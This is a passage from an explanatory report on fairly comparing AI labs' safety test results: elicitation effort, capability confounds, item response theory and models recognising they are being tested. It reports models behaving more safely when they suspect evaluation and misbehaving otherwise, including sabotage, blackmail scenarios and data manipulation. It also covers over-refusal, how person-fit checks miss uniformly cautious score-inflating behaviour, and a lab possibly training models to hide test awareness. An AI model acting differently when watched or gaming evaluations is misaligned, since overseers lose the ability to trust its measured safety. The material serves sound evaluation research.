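Effort matters just as much in tests of dangerous abilities, where weak elicitation makes a model look safer. If a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts, its expected score with one attempt is 10%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two labs with identical models could therefore publish 10% and 65% because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

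xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) shows how hard published scores are to compare. It ranks six models on CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 78.1%. xAI reports Grok's score without its usual safeguards and took the other scores from their developers' system cards. It gives the reasoning setting for five of the six models but doesn't state the number of attempts, the tools or the limit on tokens for any of them. With those differences unknown, gaps of two or three points say little about which model is more dangerous.

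Two xAI model cards give very different comparisons of the same models on SWE-Marathon, a long coding test. In July, Grok 4.5 led with 29.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.0%. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported results from a new version of the test, with each rival model running in its own developer's harness. Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% and Grok 4.5 scored 29.4%, the lowest of the eight models listed. Because the test had also changed, the harness may explain only part of the rise. But if SWE-Marathon measured a dangerous ability, Opus would have looked much less dangerous in the July table than in the August one.

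Companies also choose different kinds of test. Three of the five biology and chemistry tests in the Grok 4.5 card are multiple-choice. An earlier system card from Anthropic lists longer virology tasks, a trial of how much the model helps people, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and similar work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Multiple-choice questions can show that a model has relevant knowledge, but they are much worse at showing whether it can guide someone through a difficult procedure. A low score on them is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low score in Anthropic's trial would be.

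Fine-tuning, or further training for a specific task, can bring out more ability than better prompts or tools. A former OpenAI employee argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that labs should build and test fine-tuned versions, such as a model trained to be as good as possible at designing biological weapons. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to this, and it was unclear from its public reports whether it had done so. One commenter pointed out that the most capable version of a model often doesn't exist at release, because users keep building better tools for it. Even a thorough test can therefore underestimate what the model will be able to do a year later.

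### The minimum for a fair comparison

Before comparing two labs' results, a reader needs the following from both:

| | Resistance to attack | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | The product with its safeguards on | The model with its safeguards off |
| Attempts | How many attacks and requests, and how many successes counted as a failure of the model | How many tries per task, and whether one success was enough |
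| Budget | Total money or hours, including searches that found nothing | Reasoning setting, tokens and time per task |
| Skill | Who attacked, and whether they could adapt to the model's answers | Tools, work on prompts and any fine-tuning |
| Refusals | How often the model refused harmless requests | Whether a refusal counted as an inability to do the task |

When budgets differ, scores can still be compared if a lab reports results at several levels of effort. Suppose Lab A reports that its model solved 20% of hacking tasks with one attempt, 35% with five attempts and 50% with 25 attempts, while Lab B reports only a one-attempt score of 25%. The fair comparison is between the one-attempt scores, 20% and 25%. Lab A's score was still rising at 25 attempts, so 50% isn't the most its model can do.

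Sometimes more effort makes little difference, as when the token limit was doubled in the joint government tests of agents. Lab B could show the same by publishing its scores with five attempts and with 25 attempts. Until it does, its score of 25% is only a minimum.

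## Separating safety from general ability and from overlapping tests

Even if Lab A's lead of 98% to 92% held up on unseen prompts and under equal testing effort, it could have little to do with safety work. Some safety tests depend partly on knowledge and reasoning, so Lab A's model may score higher because it is more capable overall. And if Lab A leads on four tests that all measure the same readiness to refuse, those results are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Statistical methods can help with both problems, but they need results from many models, not just the two labs' models.

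### How much of a safety score is general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's ability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the ability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, as a percentage.

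| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 78% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting attack | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
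| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four benchmarks follow ability at least as closely as those tests do. A lab could raise its scores on these four benchmarks by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. The negative figures mean that more able models did worse.

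Benchmarks on the same subject can belong to different groups. One example is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards being right. RMS calibration error measures only the mismatch and had a correlation of 20.1%. Ren and colleagues prefer measures like RMS calibration error to correcting scores for ability afterwards, because they expect people to ignore the correction.

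The correlations can also change as models change. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open models by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, found no significant correlation (0.20) between reasoning ability and resistance to a well-known family of human-written jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.31 on a similar set of jailbreaks.

### Comparing the labs at equal ability

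To adjust for ability, an outsider plots many models' safety scores against their ability scores and fits a line:

**safety score = constant + slope × ability + residual**

The residual is how far a model's score lies above or below the typical score for its ability. Subtracting Lab B's residual from Lab A's gives:

**adjusted gap = raw gap − slope × (A's ability − B's ability)**

Suppose Lab A's model is 1.5 units more able than Lab B's, and safety scores rise by 3 points per unit. The line then attributes 4.5 points of the six-point gap to ability, which leaves an adjusted gap of 1.5. If safety scores instead fell by 2 points per unit, Lab A would be expected to score 3 points below Lab B, so the adjusted gap would be 9. The adjustment makes little difference where ability has little to do with safety, as with resistance to attack in the UK AI Security Institute's contest.

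The slope depends on which models the outsider includes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used a rank-based version of this method to study tests of agent safety. In one of the tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The correlation between general knowledge and correctly clearing the harmless records was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more able models tended to behave worse, but the correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers added more models. An outsider who relied on the smaller sets would have corrected far too much for general ability.

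The adjustment also depends on how ability is measured. Wang and colleagues used two tests of knowledge, so their adjustment doesn't account for any advantage from better planning or tool use. It did show that some agreement between safety tests has little to do with knowledge. After the adjustment, models' scores on AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with their scores on a separate jailbreak test. The interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), and the result isn't evidence about safety in general because both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests.

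A more basic objection is that the adjustment can remove real safety differences from the scores. An able model may detect that a series of innocent-looking questions adds up to a plan for a weapon, while a weaker model misses it. That makes the able model safer, but the adjustment removes this advantage from its score. Ren and colleagues accept that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores also rise with ability, more able models will probably have more of that property. They argue that safety researchers should then work on something else, because the problem will shrink anyway.

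Differences in safety spending cause a similar error. Labs with the most able models may also spend the most on safety. If so, the line relating safety scores to general ability will slope upwards even if ability itself has no effect on safety, and adjusting for ability will remove part of the effect of safety work that the adjustment was meant to reveal.

Someone choosing a model to use should therefore look at the raw gap, since it makes no difference to them whether safe behaviour comes from safety training or from general ability. The adjusted gap is more useful for judging whether Lab A's safety work has achieved more than Lab B's, though it is only a rough estimate.

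### Item response theory

Overlap between tests calls for a different method. Item response theory, which exam boards use for tests such as the GRE, works with the answers to individual prompts instead of total scores. Its standard formula is:

**P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

- P(pass) is the probability that a particular model gives the safe answer to a particular prompt.
- θ (theta) is the model's level on whatever the test measures. Its usual name is "ability", but on a refusal test it is closer to a readiness to refuse.
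- b is the prompt's difficulty, the level at which a model passes half the time.
- a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply the pass rate rises around that level.

A model with θ = 1 passes a prompt of difficulty b = 1 half the time. A model with θ = 2 passes it 82% of the time if a = 1.5, but only 57% of the time if a = 0.3. A prompt with a = 0.3 therefore hardly distinguishes between the two models, and their results on it are mostly luck. Software estimates every θ, a and b together from the results of many models on many prompts.

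Once the software has done this for a pool of prompts, two models' levels can be compared even if the models answered different prompts from it. The estimated levels can also separate models whose raw safety scores are all close to 100%, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found.

Unlike a percentage, θ gives some prompts more weight than others. On a test with only the two prompts above, a model that passed only the sharp prompt and a model that passed only the blunt one would both score 50%, but their best-fitting levels would be about 2.3 and −0.3. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI evaluation, warns that readers can easily misinterpret unexplained differences like this. Safety scores have a further problem because the weights depend on how well each prompt separates the models in the sample, not on how much harm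 a wrong answer could do, so a failure on a prompt about nerve gas may count for less than one on a prompt about song lyrics.

### Eight benchmarks, two or three traits

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues report what they believe is the largest analysis of this kind. They ran eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 prompts in total, on up to 192 models and estimated each model's level on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few underlying traits that would explain why some benchmarks rank models alike.

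One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Trait | Benchmarks that define it | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

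Models' levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so the two tests are near-duplicates. If Lab A beats Lab B on HarmBench, a second win on SORRY-Bench adds little evidence. OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal, so a model scores well by answering harmless requests. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

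The evidence against a single safety trait is much stronger than the evidence for three, because two traits fit better by some statistical criteria. The trait names are also only summaries, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, fell under "truthfulness". TruthfulQA was among the benchmarks that tracked general ability most closely in 2024, so the "truthfulness" trait may partly measure general ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can't rule that out because they included no tests of ability.

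### Why one averaged score misleads

Suppose Lab A's model gives safe answers to 98% of harmful requests and helpful answers to 74% of harmless ones. Lab B's figures are 92% and 90%. Now average them in two ways:

| Tests in the average | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal test, one test of harmless requests | 86.0% | 91.0% |
| Four near-identical refusal tests, one test of harmless requests | 93.2% | 91.6% |

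Adding three near-duplicate tests puts Lab A ahead, although neither model has changed. A company that picks its own tests can get ahead this way even if it runs every test fairly.

Averaging safety tests can also hide differences between models when strictness raises scores on some tests and lowers them on others. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the correlations between the three averaged −0.18, so a middling average could belong to a strict model, a permissive one or one in between. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation to 0.78. But the reversed scores reward refusing harmless requests, so the combined score consistently measures strictness rather than safety. Mixing unlike tests also undermined the static safety ranking in SSP-Bench.

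In a post on their study, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers suggest asking whether each new benchmark measures something the others don't, and whether it points in the same direction as they do. For two labs, the simplest solution is to compare refusals and over-refusals separately. If Lab A does better on one and Lab B on the other, the overall winner depends on how much weight the reader gives each kind of mistake. A hospital deploying a chatbot for patients and a security firm that needs help analysing malware will reasonably choose different weights.

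### Whether strict models must refuse harmless requests

A lab with a high over-refusal rate might argue that it is the price of safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found many exceptions. They tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, which includes both harmless and harmful prompts. These are four of them:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave harmful answers to harmful prompts |
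|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit a trade-off between the two measures, but Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both. Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two kinds of failure (−0.03) and concluded that they are largely independent.

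That figure depends heavily on Airavata, which refused harmless prompts at more than three times the rate of any other model. Without Airavata, the published results give a correlation of about −0.40, which suggests a moderate trade-off, although 20 models are too few to be sure. The measurement of harmful answers was also unreliable. Two judge models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful answers (0.36), and such disagreement tends to make any real relationship harder to detect.

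Small samples can also create a false trade-off. Wang and colleagues compared models' AgentHarm scores with how often they correctly cleared harmless records in R-Judge. The correlation across seven models was −0.64, which suggested a strong trade-off, but across 18 models it was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

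The negative link in the August study is better supported because it comes from 134 models, but it is only a tendency. Qwen's result shows that a model can have a low failure rate on harmful requests without a high rate of over-refusal, at least on OR-Bench.

Some scoring rules reward models for labeling everything unsafe. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

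### Mixed signals within one benchmark

A single benchmark can measure both safety and general ability. Ai2's researchers extended item response theory so that a model's result on each prompt could depend on several traits, then applied it to more than 34,000 prompts from 16 benchmarks. The software's input did not identify which benchmarks were about safety, but the two main traits in the results matched safety and general reasoning.

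Most jailbreak tests followed the safety trait closely, but several benchmarks were mixed:

- HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests followed safety, while its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", leaned towards reasoning.
- WildJailbreak has 2,250 prompts, of which 250 are harmless. The harmful prompts followed safety and the harmless ones leaned towards reasoning.
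- XSTest, which is half harmful and half harmless, was split almost evenly between the two traits.
- BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what to answer it.

Ren and colleagues had found a similar division within BBQ. Scores on questions that contained enough information to answer had a 77% correlation with general ability. On ambiguous questions, where the right response is to say that the answer is unknown, the correlation was −37%. If Lab A leads Lab B by six points on BBQ as a whole, its model may just be better at reading comprehension. A lead on the ambiguous questions alone would be better evidence that its model is less biased.

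Ai2 found two traits and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two or three. The lists don't conflict, because an analysis can only find traits that its tests measure, and Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks while the August study had none. All the models in Ai2's analysis were released by March 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. A simple average score was also slightly better than Ai2's method at predicting how models would rank on prompts left out of the analysis, so the method is more useful for deciding which prompts belong together than for ranking models.

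### The problem of too few models

Psychologists usually calibrate an exam on thousands of people, but AI researchers have tens or hundreds of models and far more prompts. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects four estimation methods. They simulated data resembling six well-known AI benchmarks under 18,000 sets of conditions, so they could check the estimates against the true values. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates for individual prompts when there were few models or when the models' abilities were similar.

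Asking each model the same question many times doesn't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repetition may reduce the noise in one model's answers but adds no independent test-takers. Related models also add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Of the 192 models in the August study, 36 were from Alibaba's Qwen family.

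Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this problem by splitting their models into two halves. They picked the 25 prompts that seemed to separate models best in one half, then tested how well the same prompts separated models in the other. With the standard method, the prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. The researchers therefore added a statistical penalty against extreme estimates, which raised the figures to 68% and 76%, and used this version for their main results.

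Broad patterns, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench nearly duplicating each other, are fairly reliable because they draw on hundreds of prompts. Claims about single prompts, or about a small difference in θ between two labs, need more caution. Before accepting one, a reader should look for a split-half check like this one or a margin of error that accounts for the number of models.

### Looking for odd answer patterns

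Item response theory also predicts which prompts a model should pass. If two prompts have a = 1.5, a model with θ = 1 has a 95% chance of passing an easy one (b = −1) and a 5% chance of passing a hard one (b = 3). Passing only the easy prompt is about 400 times as likely as passing only the hard one, though both give a score of 50%. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, given its level. Examiners use such statistics to look for cheating.

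Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to make models' scores on 196 HarmBench prompts misrepresent their normal behaviour. They told the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every prompt. Others received it only for the category of harm they handled worst, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

| When the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged |
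|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% |
| On every prompt | 35% |

A model that becomes more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ, so its answers show no unusual pattern. Comparing its θ with an earlier estimate for the same model works better than looking for unusual patterns. This comparison caught 84% of these runs, but it requires a trustworthy earlier estimate.

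The researchers set the person-fit check's false-positive rate at 10%, so a single flag is limited evidence that a model is changing its behaviour selectively. If 10 models in 100 were doing so, the check would catch about nine of them but also flag about nine of the 90 ordinary models, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

Testers who keep a model's old answers can also check whether the company still serves the model they scored. One service's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions changed in two months, when ordinary variation would explain about 2%. A published score can therefore be out of date even if the model's name is the same.

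Person-fit statistics might help detect test-specific tuning, but this is a conjecture. If Lab A had trained on the published prompts, its model might pass hard published prompts and fail easy unseen ones. An outsider could look for this pattern by mixing the two kinds of prompt, but would first have to run the unseen prompts on many other models to estimate their difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistics only on models that were following an instruction, and warn that models trained to behave differently may be harder to catch.

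Tuning that raised the score evenly across the test would be much harder to detect, because it would resemble the uniform caution that the check mostly missed. Comparing Lab A's new model with its old one wouldn't reliably reveal such tuning either, since a real improvement in safety would also raise θ.

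## Allowing for models that recognise a test

Fresh prompts can expose a model that its developer has tuned to the old ones, but they may still look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not this changes its behaviour. It doesn't require training towards the particular test. Even in an unfamiliar scenario, a model may notice that the user is behaving implausibly or that the inbox contains a suspiciously convenient secret. If it then behaves more carefully, its scores on published and unseen prompts will be too high by about the same amount, so comparing them won't reveal the inflation.

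A lab can produce this effect without meaning to. OpenAI looked back at a stage of o3's training that aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The model said its alignment was being tested in 2% of its answers to alignment tests at the start of that stage and in 20.6% by the end, although the training included no such tests.

### Recognising, saying and acting

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without behaving differently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured recognition and mention separately in six open models. To measure recognition, they compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair suggested a real user and the other suggested an evaluator. They then looked for the same difference in the model's activity on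 other prompts.

In every model, this internal signal separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt looks more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a judge model read 3,000 answers from each model to honesty-test questions and found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in 94% to 99.8% of them. The internal signal was also only weakly correlated (at most 0.19) with whether an answer contained a remark about being tested.

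A model can act differently in a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The models still used more type hints in tests, by 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

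The evidence on whether voiced awareness of a test changes safety scores is mixed. Researchers compared eight open models' answers to the same prompts, with and without remarks about being tested in the reasoning, and found negligible to small differences. But Bharadwaj reports that the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that voiced awareness inflated the measured safety of newer open models. A reader who knows that 20% of a model's answers mentioned a test therefore can't work out how many points to take off its score.

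### What 37 open models did

In the broadest study of the subject, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues ran eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| What the researchers did | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Asked models to label 500 conversations as tests or real use | 37 | 24 beat chance; best AUROC 0.714 |
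| Presented 2,587 tasks as real and as hypothetical | 1 | Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when hypothetical |
| Put harmful requests into four other framings | 35 | 21 of 140 changes in compliance were significant |
| Reworded questions about whether developers were watching | 36 | Even neutral rewording made 13 models less accurate |
| Told models that they were being tested | 35 | 21 got worse at spotting tests; most others improved |
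| Varied a prompt's format and purpose independently | 32 | Best AUROC fell to 0.622 |
| Read and altered models' internal activity | 35 for reading | Signal present in nearly all; altering it changed one model's safety |
| Searched a small model for single "awareness" features | 1 | Found mostly formatting |

How well a model recognised a test depended more on its training than on its size. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to the AUROC, although models of 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Letting Qwen3 models reason first made no measurable difference. The Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families had the best results, but the leaders' margins of error overlap. People scored 0.819 on this task in an earlier study.

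Much of the apparent recognition was a reaction to format. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.676 on the conversations but 0.508, close to chance, once format no longer indicated the answer. It labelled almost everything laid out like a benchmark question as a test, including prompts from ordinary use.

On average, models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in their original form. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models behaved safely only when they thought they were being tested, saying that the situation was real should have raised compliance. These averages therefore don't support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety in use.

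Some models did react strongly to framing. Calling the request hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one Qwen2 model. But models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less affected by framing (a correlation of −0.79, which remained after adjusting for model size). This was the only significant correlation among the 15 that the researchers calculated between their measures of awareness.

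These experiments mostly show how models react to being told something, which may differ from how they react to their own suspicions. Nayan and colleagues came closer to testing the latter by pushing a Llama model's internal activity towards "evaluation". This raised the attack success rate by 7.5 points, while a random push of the same kind lowered it by 2.5 points. At least in this model, being in a test-like state made behaviour less safe.

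### Making scenarios more believable

The obvious remedy is to make the test look less like a test. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, works much like the automated audit in the blackmail experiments. An auditor model improvises the user's messages and the tool results from a short outline.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added two measures to make models less likely to recognise a test. A second model checks each of the auditor's messages for realism before it is sent and can require a rewrite. Anthropic's researchers also edited the outlines by hand, adding specific names and places, cutting phrases that implied nobody was watching, and moving temptations later in the conversation, among more ordinary material.

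| Change to Petri | Median relative fall in voiced awareness, Claude models |
|---|---|
| Edited outlines only | 21.7% |
| Realism check only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

With both measures, a model that had voiced suspicion in 20% of conversations would do so in about 10.5%. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models tested, except that several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some of these had missed the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave. A fall in misconduct after a realism edit can therefore mean that the model did not notice the opportunity.

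Petri's measures target avoidable slips, such as inconsistent tool results. They don't remove cues that are part of the scenario, such as giving an AI unusual authority. This may limit how well they work, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that whether a model recognises a test depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the setting is.

In one later method, the tested model criticises the auditor's draft messages and chooses the most believable version. This cut voiced awareness by about half compared with standard Petri. When shown an audit and a real conversation, three of the four tested models also picked the audit as the real one roughly three times as often, though still less than the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. The method uses a lot of compute, and for two Claude models, using a similar amount to run more attempts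 found more misconduct.

Another approach is to base tests on real software or conversations. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes how Google DeepMind gave Gemini coding tasks in the company's own safety research software. In one, the model reviewed an upgrade to a system that monitors models for scheming, which a misaligned model would have a reason to sabotage. Testers can also replay real users' conversations, which models seldom recognise as tests.

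### Why one correction won't fit every lab

If models' awareness of being tested raised every lab's score by the same amount, the gaps between labs wouldn't change, but the evidence suggests that awareness raises some scores and lowers others.

Claude models have misbehaved more when they were less aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a graph from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in which misaligned behaviour rises as voiced awareness falls. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 report similar results. For Mythos 5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The suppression may have side effects that cause some of the misconduct, so it is uncertain how much of the increase comes from lower awareness.

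Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a different pattern in Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, which examines the model on three tests, including a version of the blackmail scenario and ODCV-Bench. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and picked out runs in which Gemini clearly regarded the situation as artificial. Gemini behaved unethically in those runs almost as often as it did overall.

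Gemini's behaviour depended on which kind of artificial situation it took the test for. It misbehaved less when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more when it described a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Both kinds of description could appear in the same run, as when Gemini called its situation "a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway and praised the "incredibly clever puzzle".

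*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of ability than when it treated them as tests of safety.

Google DeepMind acknowledges having no direct evidence that Gemini's beliefs caused its behaviour. The explanation is convenient for the company, because cheating at a supposed puzzle sounds better than dishonesty. But the researchers point out that it doesn't excuse the model, since real work can also feel like a puzzle.

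Gemini's results in more realistic tests are consistent with this. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), which adapts Petri's approach to test for sabotage, reports misconduct in about 2–3% of simulated runs. Sabotage tended to fall close to zero when the simulations were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. In one scenario, deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. That edit removed a motive for sabotage as well as a clue that the scenario was a test, so lower awareness can't explain the whole drop.

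The method in which the tested model criticises the auditor's drafts gives the most direct comparison between labs, because the researchers applied it to several companies' models. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and fell slightly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, possibly because the more realistic audits were also gentler and more gradual. The researchers suspect that this made the Claude models more likely to give in to users, while GPT-5.5 faced less harmful requests.

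Even a separate correction for each lab could go wrong, because models from the same lab can respond differently to recognising a test. OpenAI reports that o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. According to Hobbhahn, removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and injecting it reduced such behaviour. This is closer to the Claude pattern than to that of GPT-5.5, also an OpenAI model.

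### Comparing each model with itself

Since no general correction is available, the effect has to be measured for each model. Suppose Lab A and Lab B both go through the same audit, and testers then repeat it with more believable versions of the same scenarios:

| | Original audit | More realistic audit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, misconduct | 2% | 6% | +4 |
| Lab B, misconduct | 8% | 5% | −3 |
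| Lab A, voiced awareness | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Lab B, voiced awareness | 12% | 4% | −8 |

In the more realistic audit, Lab A's six-point lead becomes a one-point deficit. A common correction that added four points to both labs' original misconduct rates would have left the lead at six. With 1,000 independent runs per cell, the one-point difference has a 95% interval of about −1 to 3, so this audit doesn't show that either model is safer.

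The procedure is as follows:

1. Report the share of runs with voiced awareness beside each score, and say what the model thought the test was for.
2. Rerun the audit with more realistic scenarios. Check that awareness fell, and count how many runs reached the point where the model noticed the temptation.
3. Work out the change for each model, and only then compare the labs on the more realistic version.

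Skipping the second step and just discarding the runs in which a model voiced suspicion would leave each model with a different test, because those runs probably come from the least believable scenarios, and perhaps from the ones with the strongest temptations.

Awareness rates are comparable only if they are measured with the same instrument. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, the company found that Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of being tested more often than some recent Claude models, while Petri's data indicated the opposite. The measurement also depends on access to the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind could read Gemini's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's and GPT's, so it measured awareness for Gemini alone. An outsider comparing labs may have only summaries for all of them, and these can omit remarks about being tested.

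Sometimes a model recognises tests so often that its safety score is worth little. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside tester declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

### When a model says nothing

Voiced awareness gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test. Testers can get a rough maximum by showing the model a test and a real conversation side by side and asking which is which. One of the Gemini researchers warns that this maximum may be far too high, because telling a model that one of the two is a test makes the test much easier to spot. Neither figure shows whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour.

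When a model mentions being tested less often, the change can also be hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to decide whether to falsify a log. Between a late stage of o3's ability training and its release, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop mentioning the grader.

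Examining a model's internals may help show whether it recognises a test, and Anthropic does this for its own models. It reports that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested is significant and "not always verbalized". Outsiders can run such checks on open models but usually not on commercial ones. Even with access, the signal may reflect a prompt's format rather than recognition of a test, as it did in part of the 37-model study.

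This leaves a loophole in the first step of the procedure, because a lab could train its model not to mention tests and then publish a lower awareness rate without changing how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A low rate is better evidence if the lab also states that it did not train the model against mentioning tests.

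## Checking scores against behaviour in real use

Conversations that real users have already had make the most believable tests. In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that uses such conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The forecast estimates behaviour in use, the part of a safety score that test results alone can't isolate. The developer can then check the forecast against what the released model does.

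### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Use automated auditing software to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
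4. Fix the list of categories and the grading instructions, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The new model receives the earlier part of the conversation as it happened, including the old model's replies. It answers only once, so the simulation can't show how the user would have reacted to its reply. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

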